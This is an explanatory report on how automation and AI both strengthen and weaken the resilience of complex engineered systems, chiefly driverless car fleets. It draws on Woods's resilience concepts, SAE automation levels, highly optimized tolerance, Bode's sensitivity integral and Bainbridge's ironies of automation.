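# How autonomy and AI both strengthen and weaken the resilience of complex engineered systems

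## What resilience and autonomy mean in engineered systems

A complex engineered system is a costly, safety-relevant system of many interacting technical, human and organisational parts. Examples include power grids, airliners with their crews and controllers, and fleets of driverless taxis. The system's resilience is its ability to keep or recover its essential functions when something disturbs it, including events that nobody planned for. Automation and artificial intelligence (AI) can both raise and lower resilience. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses cameras or radar to detect obstacles ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is close. If a driver looking down at a phone misses a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the car brakes anyway. On an unlit road at night, the same function may fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, and then the car slows only if the driver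 brakes.

Software does not get tired or drunk, it reacts in a fraction of a second, and engineers who correct a fault once can send the correction to every car in a fleet. This report examines the claim that these gains come with three drawbacks. Automation can narrow the operating envelope, the full range of conditions in which a system works, if the software copes with fewer unusual situations than the people it replaces. It can add opacity, making it harder for users, engineers and regulators to know why the system acted as it did and what it will do next. It can also introduce new failure modes, or distinct ways of failing. For example, braking software can make a car brake hard on a motorway because of a shadow, which does not happen in a car without it. Yu, Lakemond and Holmberg (2024), who looked at systems outside road traffic, call AI a double-edged sword for resilience. How much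 it helps or harms a given system is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by resilience.

### Four senses of resilience

David Woods, a systems engineer at the Ohio State University, found that engineers use "resilience" in at least four ways: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and what he later called sustained adaptability (*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, 2015).

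Rebound is the return to normal operation after a disruption. A driverless taxi rebounds if it breaks a sensor against a bollard, a crew collects it, and it carries passengers again the next morning. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw. For example, car designers expected that a brake circuit could leak, so they gave cars two separate circuits.

Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch and adapt when events pass the limits a system was designed for. Few drivers have met a flooded junction where a police officer is waving cars the wrong way up a one-way street, but most get through by slowing down, reading the officer's gestures and breaking a rule they would normally keep. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes the opposite, brittleness, as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance once events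 push a system beyond its boundaries. A driverless car that halts in the flooded junction and stays there is brittle in this sense, even if halting is the safest thing it can do by itself.

Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years rather than minutes. A taxi service has it if the company can keep revising its software, staffing and arrangements with the fire brigade as the city adds tram lines, electric scooters and new rules for both.

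Increasing one kind of resilience can reduce another. In *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg gives the example of composite power-line poles, which survive storms better than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder. Similarly, the sensors in a modern car's bumper help prevent knocks but make the bumper slower to repair after one. A claim that AI makes a system "more resilient" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of resilience. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because some people are thinking of robustness and others of graceful extensibility.

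Woods also objects to treating resilience as a property that a system simply has. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) describes it as a readiness to adapt that must exist before trouble arrives, including the ability to recognise whether the plan still fits. His example is space shuttle mission control, whose staff trained hard for anomalies but expected the next one to match nothing they had rehearsed. He argues that plans, procedures and automation always leave gaps and that people fill them, which he calls a "fundamentally human capability". He made that judgement in 2018, and the definition of resilience does not require it, so whether software can fill such gaps is an empirical question.

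Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who helped to found the field with Woods, defines resilience in *Epilogue*, a chapter on measuring it, as a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that required operations continue in both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel (2020), in *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, divides this into four abilities: to respond to threats and opportunities, to monitor what happens inside and outside the organisation, to anticipate the effects of actions and long-term changes in demands and resources, and to learn from what goes well and what goes wrong. In a driverless taxi service, the cars do most of the responding. Engineers and managers still do most of the anticipating and learning, and they may do it well or badly regardless of how good the driving software is.

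### Automation, autonomy and AI

*Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019), a paper about crewless ships, distinguishes automation from autonomy, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Automation means that linked processes perform satisfactorily in a changing environment without human intervention. Autonomy means that the system also governs its own performance. To do so, it must sense events, form an abstract picture of its own condition and surroundings, and choose among possible actions according to its goals and limits.

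Definitions of AI vary, but in driving the term mostly refers to software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. An old cruise control is automation without AI. A camera system that recognises pedestrians and only sounds a warning uses AI but does not control the car. A driverless taxi combines automation, autonomy and AI, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. Its behaviour is hard to explain mainly because of the AI, since nobody wrote down the rules that training produced. Driver inattention is a problem of automation, and a simple rule-based function can cause it as easily as a neural network can.

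The maker of an ordinary machine can print its limits in a manual and leave the user to stay within them. Gorman and Payne point out that a complex autonomous system may have no user at hand to notice bad conditions and shut down risky functions. It therefore needs a way to protect itself in conditions far outside its normal operating range.

Road-vehicle engineers mostly avoid the word "autonomous" because it suggests self-government, the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) reported. Their standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, and the standards body ISO. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination.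 It then defines six levels, which describe what parts of the task the human driver and the system each perform.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the function cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
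| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, without limits on where | System | System |

In this vocabulary, an automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at Level 3 or above. Most driverless taxis are at Level 4. Emergency braking has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. "Driver assistance" officially means only Level 1, but in everyday use it also includes partial automation and emergency braking. The everyday meaning is more useful for questions of safety, because a human driver remains responsible in all these cases.

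The large step in driving automation is between Levels 2 and 3. In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, Brooke and Visnic (2021) interviewed Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard and rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" outright. At Level 2 the driver must be ready to take over with or without notice, whereas a Level 3 system must manage urgent situations itself and keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals for a person to take over.

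The levels describe intended roles, not how well anyone performs them. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 1 function is still classified as the driver. A Level 4 shuttle on a quiet campus is not necessarily safer than a Level 2 car, or better at coping with surprises.

### Declared limits and real ones

Every automated driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its maker declares it is designed for, such as certain roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. An ODD might be controlled-access motorways or the centre of a single city.

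The ODD is the maker's declaration of where a system can operate, and it can include conditions outside the system's actual operating envelope or leave out conditions inside it. For example, a maker may include night driving in the ODD of a car that, at higher speeds, detects a pedestrian in dark clothes too late to stop. The maker may also exclude snow out of caution, even though the same car handles it quite well. A dirty lens temporarily shrinks the envelope, and a software update can change it overnight, while the ODD stays the same. Woods holds that the boundary of a system's performance is always uncertain and shifting, that the people in charge tend to be overconfident about where it lies, and that systems are generally more brittle than those people realise. He bases this on case studies of hospitals, military organisations and space flight, so for cars it is a plausible hypothesis.

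Official definitions make failures harder to count. ISO and SAE International do not class a brief lapse of a Level 1 or Level 2 function as a system failure if the lapse comes from an inherent limit of the design. Under this definition, a steering function that loses a faded lane marking on a bend for two seconds has not failed, although the driver may think it has.

When a Level 4 automated driving system reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), or a part breaks, it must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This is "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car that loses its main electrical supply, for example, might use a backup source to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in the current lane can also qualify, because the definition covers only the risk of a crash and not the effect on vehicles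 behind, such as a bus or an ambulance.

Driverless cars sometimes need human advice rather than an emergency stop. In the interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers it past with a joystick and a video link, this is remote driving. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the vehicle counts as Level 4 only in this second case. Remote assistance puts people back into a system that passengers experience as driverless, and much of a fleet's graceful extensibility may depend on them. A few dozen staff can quickly reach what Woods calls saturation, the point at which current demands exhaust a unit's capacity to respond,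 when hundreds of cars send requests in the same minute.

### A safe fleet that stops

Safety, reliability and resilience usually improve together, which makes it easy to take one for another. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, set out the usual mathematics. Safety engineers work with risk, which adds up, over all the accident scenarios $s_i$ that they have considered, the consequence of each multiplied by its probability:

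$$F = \sum_i C(s_i) \times \Pr(s_i)$$

Reliability is the probability that a system is still working at time $t$, or $R(t) = \Pr(t_f > t)$, where $t_f$ is the time of failure. Resilience, unlike reliability, covers what happens after a failure, and Paglioni and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of it.

A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis could have a very good crash record and still stop working in a power cut. The power cut could darken the traffic lights across the city and overload the mobile network. The cars would stop, as their designers intended, and requests for help would overwhelm the remote staff. Nobody would be hurt, but the city would lose the taxi service and the stopped cars would block the streets. San Francisco had a blackout of this kind in December 2025.

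The driverless fleet may also be reliable. If each of its 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on any given day, and the causes are independent, about one car a day breaks down and a tow truck deals with it. If instead a single shared cause stops all 1,000 cars together on one day in a thousand, each car's daily reliability is still 0.999 and the average is still one stopped car a day, but roughly once every three years the whole fleet stops at once. This is correlated failure, and reliability figures for single cars do not measure it. A fleet of ageing minicabs with human drivers would have more crashes and breakdowns, but it would probably keep running through the blackout, though slowly.

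Gorman and Payne distinguish a disturbance, here the power cut, from a disruption, the loss of capability that may follow it. They judge resilience by how often disturbances turn into disruptions, how much capability is lost, and how fully and quickly the system recovers. By these measures, a fleet that falls to 600 working cars and fully recovers in two hours does better than one that falls to zero until the next morning, even if neither has a crash. Engineers also need to assess the service as a whole, because examining the 1,000 taxis one at a time would reveal no faults. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend setting resilience requirements for the whole service first, including its infrastructure sensors and cloud systems, and only then for the single vehicle.

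### What each kind of evidence can show

Hollnagel's *Epilogue* argues that resilience is something a system does, so counting accidents cannot measure it. Crash records are still the best evidence on harm, and they cover real roads and, by now, very large distances. Any comparison with human drivers depends on finding drivers who covered similar roads in similar weather, and on crashes being recorded in the same way for both groups. The blackout fleet would hardly appear in such data.

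Theory can explain why a gain in one place should bring a loss in another, and under which assumptions, but it does not show how large either will be, and a particular car may not meet the assumptions. Experiments with drivers give stronger evidence of cause and effect because the researcher decides who gets the assistance. However, volunteers in a simulator know that nothing can hit them, and an hour's session is a poor substitute for a year of habitual use. On a test track, engineers can repeat one situation until they find the speed or light level at which a function stops working. Track tests are therefore useful for assessing robustness, but they reveal little about how a system handles surprises, because engineers can test only situations that somebody thought of.

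To study opacity and new failure modes, researchers need documents more than rates. Regulators' files record what makers admitted about a defect and how often they had to repair it again, but only for defects that someone noticed and reported. Accident investigators can reconstruct a failure step by step. One good reconstruction can establish that a failure mode exists, but not how common it is, and nobody investigates accidents that a protective function prevented.

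Fleet stoppages are the closest thing to a direct test of resilience, because the company does not choose when they happen. They are few, and much of what is known about them comes from the operators. Case studies of ships, aircraft and infrastructure can show whether the pattern extends beyond cars, but they are also few, and researchers picked the cases because they looked interesting. If a trial shows that an inexpensive monitor or a better fallback removes one of the drawbacks, then that drawback came from a particular design and not from autonomy itself. Like track tests, however, trials of remedies require the people who run them to decide in advance what will go wrong.

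## Theory: why protection against expected trouble can cost protection against surprises

Engineers who plan for specific problems must decide how much effort to put into each. A company that builds driving software has limited engineers, test cars and labelled images, so work on cyclists leaves less time for fallen trees. Most of the effort sensibly goes to whatever happens most often. Theorists in physics, control engineering and safety research have argued that this makes the system worse at handling unexpected events. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which fit AI much better than others.

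### A forest planned around its fires

Highly optimized tolerance is a theory about systems that design or evolution has tuned to a hazardous environment. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle introduced it with a model of a forest, described in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or a gap. One spark lands on the grid, more likely in some areas than in others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A planner knows these probabilities and wants as many trees as possible to survive.

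Random planting works badly once the forest is dense, because nearly all the trees connect and one spark can burn most of them. A planner who adds trees one at a time, each where it most increases the number expected to survive a spark, gets compact patches with firebreaks between them. On average, trees still cover more than 90% of the grid after the spark. The firebreaks are closer together where sparks are common than where sparks are rare.

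This layout makes the forest productive but fragile. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large patches the planner left undivided, and big fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest is much less sensitive to such changes, though it loses more trees under the expected conditions.

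The same trade-off fits into a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that a system faces several kinds of trouble. Kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all events, and the designers give it an amount $r_i$ of protection, so that each event of that kind does damage $1/r_i$. With a fixed total of protection $R$, they want the lowest expected damage:

$$\min \sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i = R$$

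A little extra protection against kind $i$ lowers the expected damage at a rate of $p_i/r_i^2$. At the best split this rate must be the same for every kind, since otherwise the designers could gain by moving protection from one to another. Protection should therefore be proportional to the square root of frequency:

$$r_i = R\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}$$

Apart from constants, this is the simplest case of a model that Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse for systems of any dimension in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*.

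Suppose 90% of events are cars braking ahead, 10% are objects lying in the road, and the total protection is 10. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best split is 7.5 for braking cars and 2.5 for objects. The expected damage is then 0.9/7.5 + 0.1/2.5 = 0.16, against 0.20 for an even split. If the frequencies swap, perhaps because the cars move to a region with many rockfalls, the expected damage for the tuned design rises to 0.1/7.5 + 0.9/2.5 = 0.37, while the even split still gives 0.20.

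Only a large change produces this reversal. The tuned design outperforms the even split as long as braking cars make up more than three quarters of events, so a designer who expected 90% and meets 80% has lost nothing by tuning. Designers can also give up a little performance for some protection. Carlson and Doyle mention the common engineering practice of backing off from the peak, and Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated how much yield this sacrifices in a forest of 128 by 128 squares. They replaced the planner who maximises the average yield with one who especially dislikes large losses. The average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and fires that burn the whole forest disappeared.

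Newman and colleagues conjectured that such a design would also cope better with flawed firebreaks and changes in the pattern of sparks, but warned that caution could mean giving up more in other models. Their conjecture holds in the two-event example, where a designer who minimises the average squared damage chooses roughly 6.75 and 3.25. This choice gives up very little in normal times and avoids a good part of the loss when the frequencies swap.

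| Protection against common and rare trouble | Expected damage, frequencies as planned | Expected damage, frequencies swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 2.5 (lowest average damage) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 6.75 and 3.25 (extra weight on large losses) | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 5 and 5 (even split) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A kind of trouble that nobody listed is worse than one whose frequency the designers misjudged. Its assumed frequency is zero, so the system gets no protection against it. The formula then puts no limit on the damage, though in practice the size of the system does.

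The theory predicts that the sizes of accidents in real systems follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Manning and colleagues report a good match with data on wildfires, web file sizes and power cuts. This match is fairly weak support, because other mechanisms also produce power laws, and Carlson and Doyle themselves regard the power law as the least important feature of their theory. Newman and colleagues found that the two-dimensional forest model gives the wrong slope for real forest fires. Carlson and Doyle also wrote that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". *Complexity and robustness* (2002) nevertheless makes the much stronger claim that intricate structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined" in complex systems. The forest model does not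 establish this, because it shows only how the two can arise together.

Trained software closely fits the theory's assumption that protection is tuned to how often each kind of trouble is expected. Standard training adjusts a neural network to lower its average error over a set of examples, so a situation that appears once in a million examples has almost no influence unless the developers give it extra weight. The theory also assumes that total protection never grows and that protection against one kind of trouble does nothing against another, just as a firebreak in the north of a forest is useless in the south. These two assumptions fit trained software less well. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in rain may well recognise them better in fog too.

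### The waterbed in feedback control

Control engineers can prove that feedback involves a trade-off. A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and corrects it, as cruise control does when it adds power after a car slows on a hill. Some disturbances, such as a long hill, change slowly, while others, such as a series of short bumps, change many times a second. The sensitivity function $S$ gives the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency $\omega$. A magnitude of 0.1 means that the controller removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and a magnitude of 2 means that it doubles the disturbance.

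Sensitivity depends on $L$, the combined effect of the controller and the machine on a signal that travels once around the loop, through $S = 1/(1+L)$. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, discovered that the sensitivities at different frequencies are tied together:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(i\omega)| \, d\omega = 0$$

For this result to hold, the loop must be linear, meaning that a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large, and its properties must not change over time. The loop must be stable with the feedback switched on, and $L$ must be stable too. $L$ must also have at least two more poles than zeros, so that its effect falls off fast enough at high frequencies. If $L$ has unstable poles $q_k$, as in a machine that would topple without control, the right-hand side becomes $\pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(q_k)$. This is positive, so the controller has to amplify disturbances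 even more.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Suppose a controller cuts sensitivity tenfold over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The area there is −ln 10, or about −2.3, so the other frequencies must contribute +2.3. If that area is spread evenly over another band one unit wide, disturbances there become ten times larger. Over four units, they grow by a factor of about 1.8, and over ten units by about 1.26. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere.

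Faster sensors and motors let the controller spread the amplification over a wider band of frequencies, which makes it milder but doesn't remove it. A good designer also puts the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur. Like the forest, the system is then weakest where trouble is least expected. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) lists Bode's formula with other hard limits, such as Shannon's limit on communication and Turing's on computation, and describes it as the most explicit statement of the robust-yet-fragile trade-off.

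Bode's theorem is only an analogy for learned drivers. A neural network that turns camera images into steering decisions is not linear, and no theorem implies that good behaviour in one situation must lead to bad behaviour in another. "Frequency" also has a different meaning in Bode's formula, where it is how many times a second a disturbance repeats, than in the forest, where it is how often a kind of event happens. So Bode's theorem does not imply that a car with excellent control on ordinary roads will have poor control in a flooded junction. The theorem does apply, approximately, to some of the simpler control loops inside the same car, such as those that hold it at a chosen speed or in the middle of a lane.

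### Running out of room to manoeuvre

The forest planner knows the probability of every spark, but Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is about events outside the planner's model. It assumes that resources are always finite and conditions keep changing, so every system has limits and will eventually meet events beyond them. Woods calls these events model surprise, and distinguishes them from events that are merely improbable.

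A system near its limits depends on its remaining capacity for manoeuvre, meaning the range of responses it has not yet used up. The risk of saturation depends on how this reserve compares with current and imminent demands. Woods defines brittleness, in its more practical sense, as too little ability to extend the reserve when saturation threatens. A system can therefore be close to collapse while still performing perfectly, because normal output does not measure the reserve.

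*Engineering Resilient Complex Systems* (Punzo, Tewari et al., 2020) describes a flood near Brisbane in January 2011. Days of torrential rain quickly filled the reservoir behind the Wivenhoe dam past the levels at which its operators could still choose whether to release water. The operators followed their procedures without a mistake, but by the time they had to release water to save the dam, the waterways around it were already full, and the release caused a catastrophic flood.

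Woods calls this pattern decompensation. Responses fall behind as disturbances accumulate, until the system has no responses left. Systems also become brittle when their parts work at cross-purposes. A hospital ward that protects its own spare beds, for example, can leave patients stranded in the emergency department. Systems can also become brittle when people keep using an approach after the evidence has turned against it. Woods (2017), in *Autonomy and Resilience*, illustrates this with a spacewalk from the International Space Station in July 2013, after which the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in an astronaut's helmet. Drink bags had a reputation for leaking, the schedule was tight and reporting an anomaly took a lot of work, so the team blamed the drink bag and went ahead with the next spacewalk in the same suits. The water was coming from the suit itself, and the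 astronaut nearly drowned during that next spacewalk.

The schedule pressure in that case illustrates what Woods calls the law of stretched systems, by which people use any improvement to get more out of a system until it again operates near its limit. Suppose a driverless car can detect a pedestrian at night from 40 metres, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it stops in about 21 metres, with 19 to spare. An upgrade then extends its detection range to 60 metres. If the company keeps the speed at 50 km/h, the spare distance roughly doubles to 39 metres. If it raises the speed to 75 km/h instead, the car needs about 41 metres to stop and has 19 to spare, about the same as before.

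Passengers get a faster service, but the same margin in metres now gives the car less time. The car can detect the pedestrian a second late and still stop at 50 km/h, but not at 75 km/h.

The premises behind saturation and stretching are general enough to cover AI, but they also cover human drivers, hospitals and everything else. The theory therefore does not predict where a particular car's limits lie, or that software will have narrower limits than the person it replaces. It is more useful for identifying who supplies the reserve. People fill the gaps that designers leave, and Woods argues that this is why brittle systems fail less often than one would expect. If he is right, a good record achieved with an attentive human on board is the result of human and software together, and engineers cannot simply credit it to the software once the human leaves. Much of the reserve in a driverless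 fleet then comes from the remote staff.

*Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) describes a different problem with partial automation, a gap between responsibility and authority. The driver remains responsible for a manoeuvre that the software chose.

### Protection that brings its own failures

Protection can also make a system fragile because the protective mechanisms can themselves fail. Alderson and Doyle argue that most of the complexity in advanced technology exists to make it robust, since a machine that only had to work in ideal conditions could be far simpler. Much of that complexity is in automatic control systems. They consider these systems the main source of robust-yet-fragile behaviour, because the same controls that keep a system steady can wreck it if they fail or someone hijacks them. Csete and Doyle, in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*,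 find similar layers of feedback in living cells and attribute them to the same demand for robustness.

One of Alderson and Doyle's examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose flight control computer crashed shortly after launch. Control passed to a backup that had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight. A spare computer protects against a broken circuit but not against a bug that both computers share. Driverless fleets have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that computer drivers lack the independence that human drivers have from one another, which makes correlated failure possible.

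Alderson and Doyle describe a spiral in which each new protection allows a system to do more, the new activity exposes it to new disturbances, and engineers add further protection against those. Punzo and colleagues cite Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which added safety devices can likewise become sources of failure. They add that new failure modes appear as the system evolves, with engineers adding new technology to old and the surroundings changing, so testing a single component at the design stage cannot establish how resilient the system will be ten years later. They propose treating resilience as continuous learning between disruptions, in a cycle of normal operation, warning, emergency, recovery and return to normal operation.

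NASA's shuttle programme shows how that learning can fail. After losing *Challenger* in 1986, the programme changed its management and its approach to safety. But it again came to accept a known fault as normal, this time foam breaking off the fuel tank, and lost *Columbia* in 2003. Punzo and colleagues argue for their cycle and illustrate it with such cases. They did not compare organisations that use it with those that do not, which they say would be difficult.

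People can also change in response to protection. If a car corrects most lapses of attention, the driver has less reason to avoid them, which is close to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, describes a biological process that may be similar. When an organism reliably corrects the errors of its components, natural selection puts less pressure on the components, and they may become less reliable. Frank sees a parallel in the densely connected wiring of neural networks. However, his mechanism works through selection over many generations, and drivers form habits differently, so only experiments with drivers can show whether the parallel extends to them.

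More complexity does not always make a system less safe. Alderson and Doyle themselves point to the Boeing 777, a very complex aircraft that, by their account, had flown for over a decade without a fatality. They credit its feedback systems, the very high quality of its critical components, and diagnostics that let crews replace parts before they fail. Paglioni and colleagues argue that a system built for maximum reliability may be efficient yet unprepared for events outside its models, while the flexibility that helps a system recover can add parts and interactions that make it fail more often. They argue this from general principles and do not measure the size of either effect.

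### Doyle's catch

Alderson and Doyle observed that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to "demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Woods later named this problem Doyle's catch. A successful demonstration shows that a function is possible, but most of the work may still lie ahead, because making a function work in ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work in all other conditions. People easily take the demonstration as a sign that the product is nearly finished.

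Alderson and Doyle compare a real building with one in a computer game. The virtual building can have the same rooms and appearance, but it needs no insulation, drains or foundations, because it never rains there and nothing decays. Similarly, a driverless car on a dry, mapped route with cooperative traffic can do without much of the protection it would need in harsher conditions.

Learned systems face a specific form of this problem, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. CSIAC, an information centre that serves the US Defense Department, explains that developers often train autonomous machines in simulation because real-world training is expensive, then transfer what the software has learned to a physical machine. Training in a detailed simulation can take months or years, and the machine may still be brittle in conditions the simulation did not contain, as when a drone moves from a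 dense city to a coast.

The early history of self-driving cars fits the pattern. In IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Toyota's research chief insists that nobody in the industry was close to full automation (Level 5), at a time when self-driving demonstrations were common at trade shows. Companies have since put Level 4 taxis into regular service, so enough work can close the gap between a demonstration and a working product, at least within a declared set of conditions. Doyle's catch is a warning about how much work that takes, not a limit on what the work can achieve.

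### If the total can grow

Anyone optimistic about AI can accept the arithmetic above but reject the assumption that total protection is fixed. More data, better sensors and faster computers increase the total available. In the two-event example, the lowest expected damage is $1.6/R$, so it halves when the total doubles. In the general formula of Manning and colleagues, expected damage also falls as total protection rises. With a total of 20, the best split is 15 and 5. The expected damage is then 0.08 if the frequencies stay as planned and 0.19 if they swap, which is still slightly better than the even split with a total of 10.

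This reply is good but limited. The trade-off remains, because an even split of 20 would do better still in the swapped world, at 0.10. But a passenger cares about the actual level of risk, and has little reason to mind that the car could in theory have been safer against rockfalls if it had been worse at following traffic. Human drivers have finite attention too, and the relevant comparison is often between software with a large and growing total and a person whose total has stayed about the same for a century.

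A larger protection budget does not help against unlisted events if all of it is divided among the listed ones. The optimist's case for unlisted events therefore depends on generalisation, the ability of trained software to handle cases that were not among its examples. Suppose a tenth of all protection works against everything, including the unforeseen. With a total of 10, an unlisted event meets a protection of 1 and does damage of 1. With a total of 100, it meets a protection of 10 and does damage of 0.1. If nothing carries over, an unlisted event meets no protection, however large the budget. Much of the disagreement about AI and resilience is about how large this fraction is and whether it grows with scale.

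Hand-written rules carry over very little to new cases, since a rule about traffic cones doesn't help with a mattress. A network that has learned to avoid solid objects in general may steer around a mattress even if its training data contained none. How well this works probably depends on whether the new case lies between familiar ones or outside them. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* considers software trained on data from dry and wet days and then used on a damp road. More data would soon fill that gap, because damp lies between the two familiar conditions. It is much less clear that more data from dry and wet days would help with the flooded junction and its police officer, which lie outside both.

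Some resources stay fixed for a given car, however much data the company collects. The car keeps the sensors it was built with, and if a child runs out from behind a van, it has the same second and a half to react. With a given sensor, software that brakes on weaker evidence will brake for more real pedestrians but also for more shadows. A better sensor can reduce both missed pedestrians and false alarms, but only in cars fitted with one.

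The law of stretched systems raises a different problem for the optimistic view, because it concerns what owners do with the technology. Even if total protection grows and carries over well to new cases, a company can use the gain to run at higher speeds, operate in worse weather or employ fewer staff. That may be a reasonable choice, and the public may benefit from it, but it leaves no more in reserve than before.

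### Observations that would tell the views apart

A developer could settle part of the dispute by excluding some kinds of situation from training and testing each new version of the software on them. If protection is a fixed total, failures in familiar situations should fall from version to version while failures in the excluded ones stay level or rise. If the software generalises, both should fall, and the gap between them should narrow as the data grow. The comparison would be clearer on unchanged hardware, because a new sensor could improve both results and hide a trade-off in the software. Somebody still had to think of the excluded situations, so even a very good result would be weaker evidence about real surprises.

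Expansion into new cities is a more natural test. A fleet that moves from a dry city to a snowy one will usually perform worse at first, and the size of that drop, before any retraining, shows how much protection has carried over. If the software is learning to generalise, the drop should shrink with each new generation. If each city instead takes about as much extra work as the last, the software is mostly learning one place at a time.

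Both the number of incidents and their causes are informative. If Punzo and colleagues are right, failures with new causes should keep appearing as the system changes, even while total failures fall. An optimist would expect new causes to become rarer with each million kilometres. An investigator could count them, provided that the company reports causes in enough detail and does not assign every new one to an existing category.

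Stretching would show up more in a company's operating decisions than in its software. One sign is whether, after an upgrade, the company adjusts speed, weather limits and staffing until the margin is back where it was. A constant crash rate alone would not show whether the software has stopped improving or is improving every year while the company uses it in harder conditions.

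## Experiments with drivers: what assistance does to the human backup

In a partially automated car, the driver has to take over when the software can't handle a situation. If supervising the software for long stretches makes drivers slower to take over, the car may perform well in ordinary traffic but badly when something unexpected happens. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem long before such cars were on sale.

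### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument comes from research on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can and leave them the tasks they cannot automate. The operators then watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Automation removes the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder.

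One reason is that skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the expert may handle the controls like a novice, yet will have to take over in an emergency, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to form a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, whereas a driver who has to take over on a motorway gets a few seconds.

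Attention also fails. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that people cannot monitor a machine for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had this kind of monitoring job. Because the most successful systems rarely need a human, they may need the largest investment in training, but car buyers usually just get a manual.

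Forty years later, Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that all these problems also apply to AI. Her main concern is people being "out of the loop", which for a driver means no longer following the driving situation, even with both hands on the wheel. Her proposed "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She thinks learned software makes this worse because drivers have to guess its limits from experience and often guess wrong. Even a correct guess can become outdated when the software changes.

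Drivers may not notice that their attention has slipped. Endsley cites a pooled analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness were barely related to objective measures of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both answers could be accurate if, as Endsley suggests, awareness becomes more variable, since drivers with less to do can look around more but can also let their attention wander.

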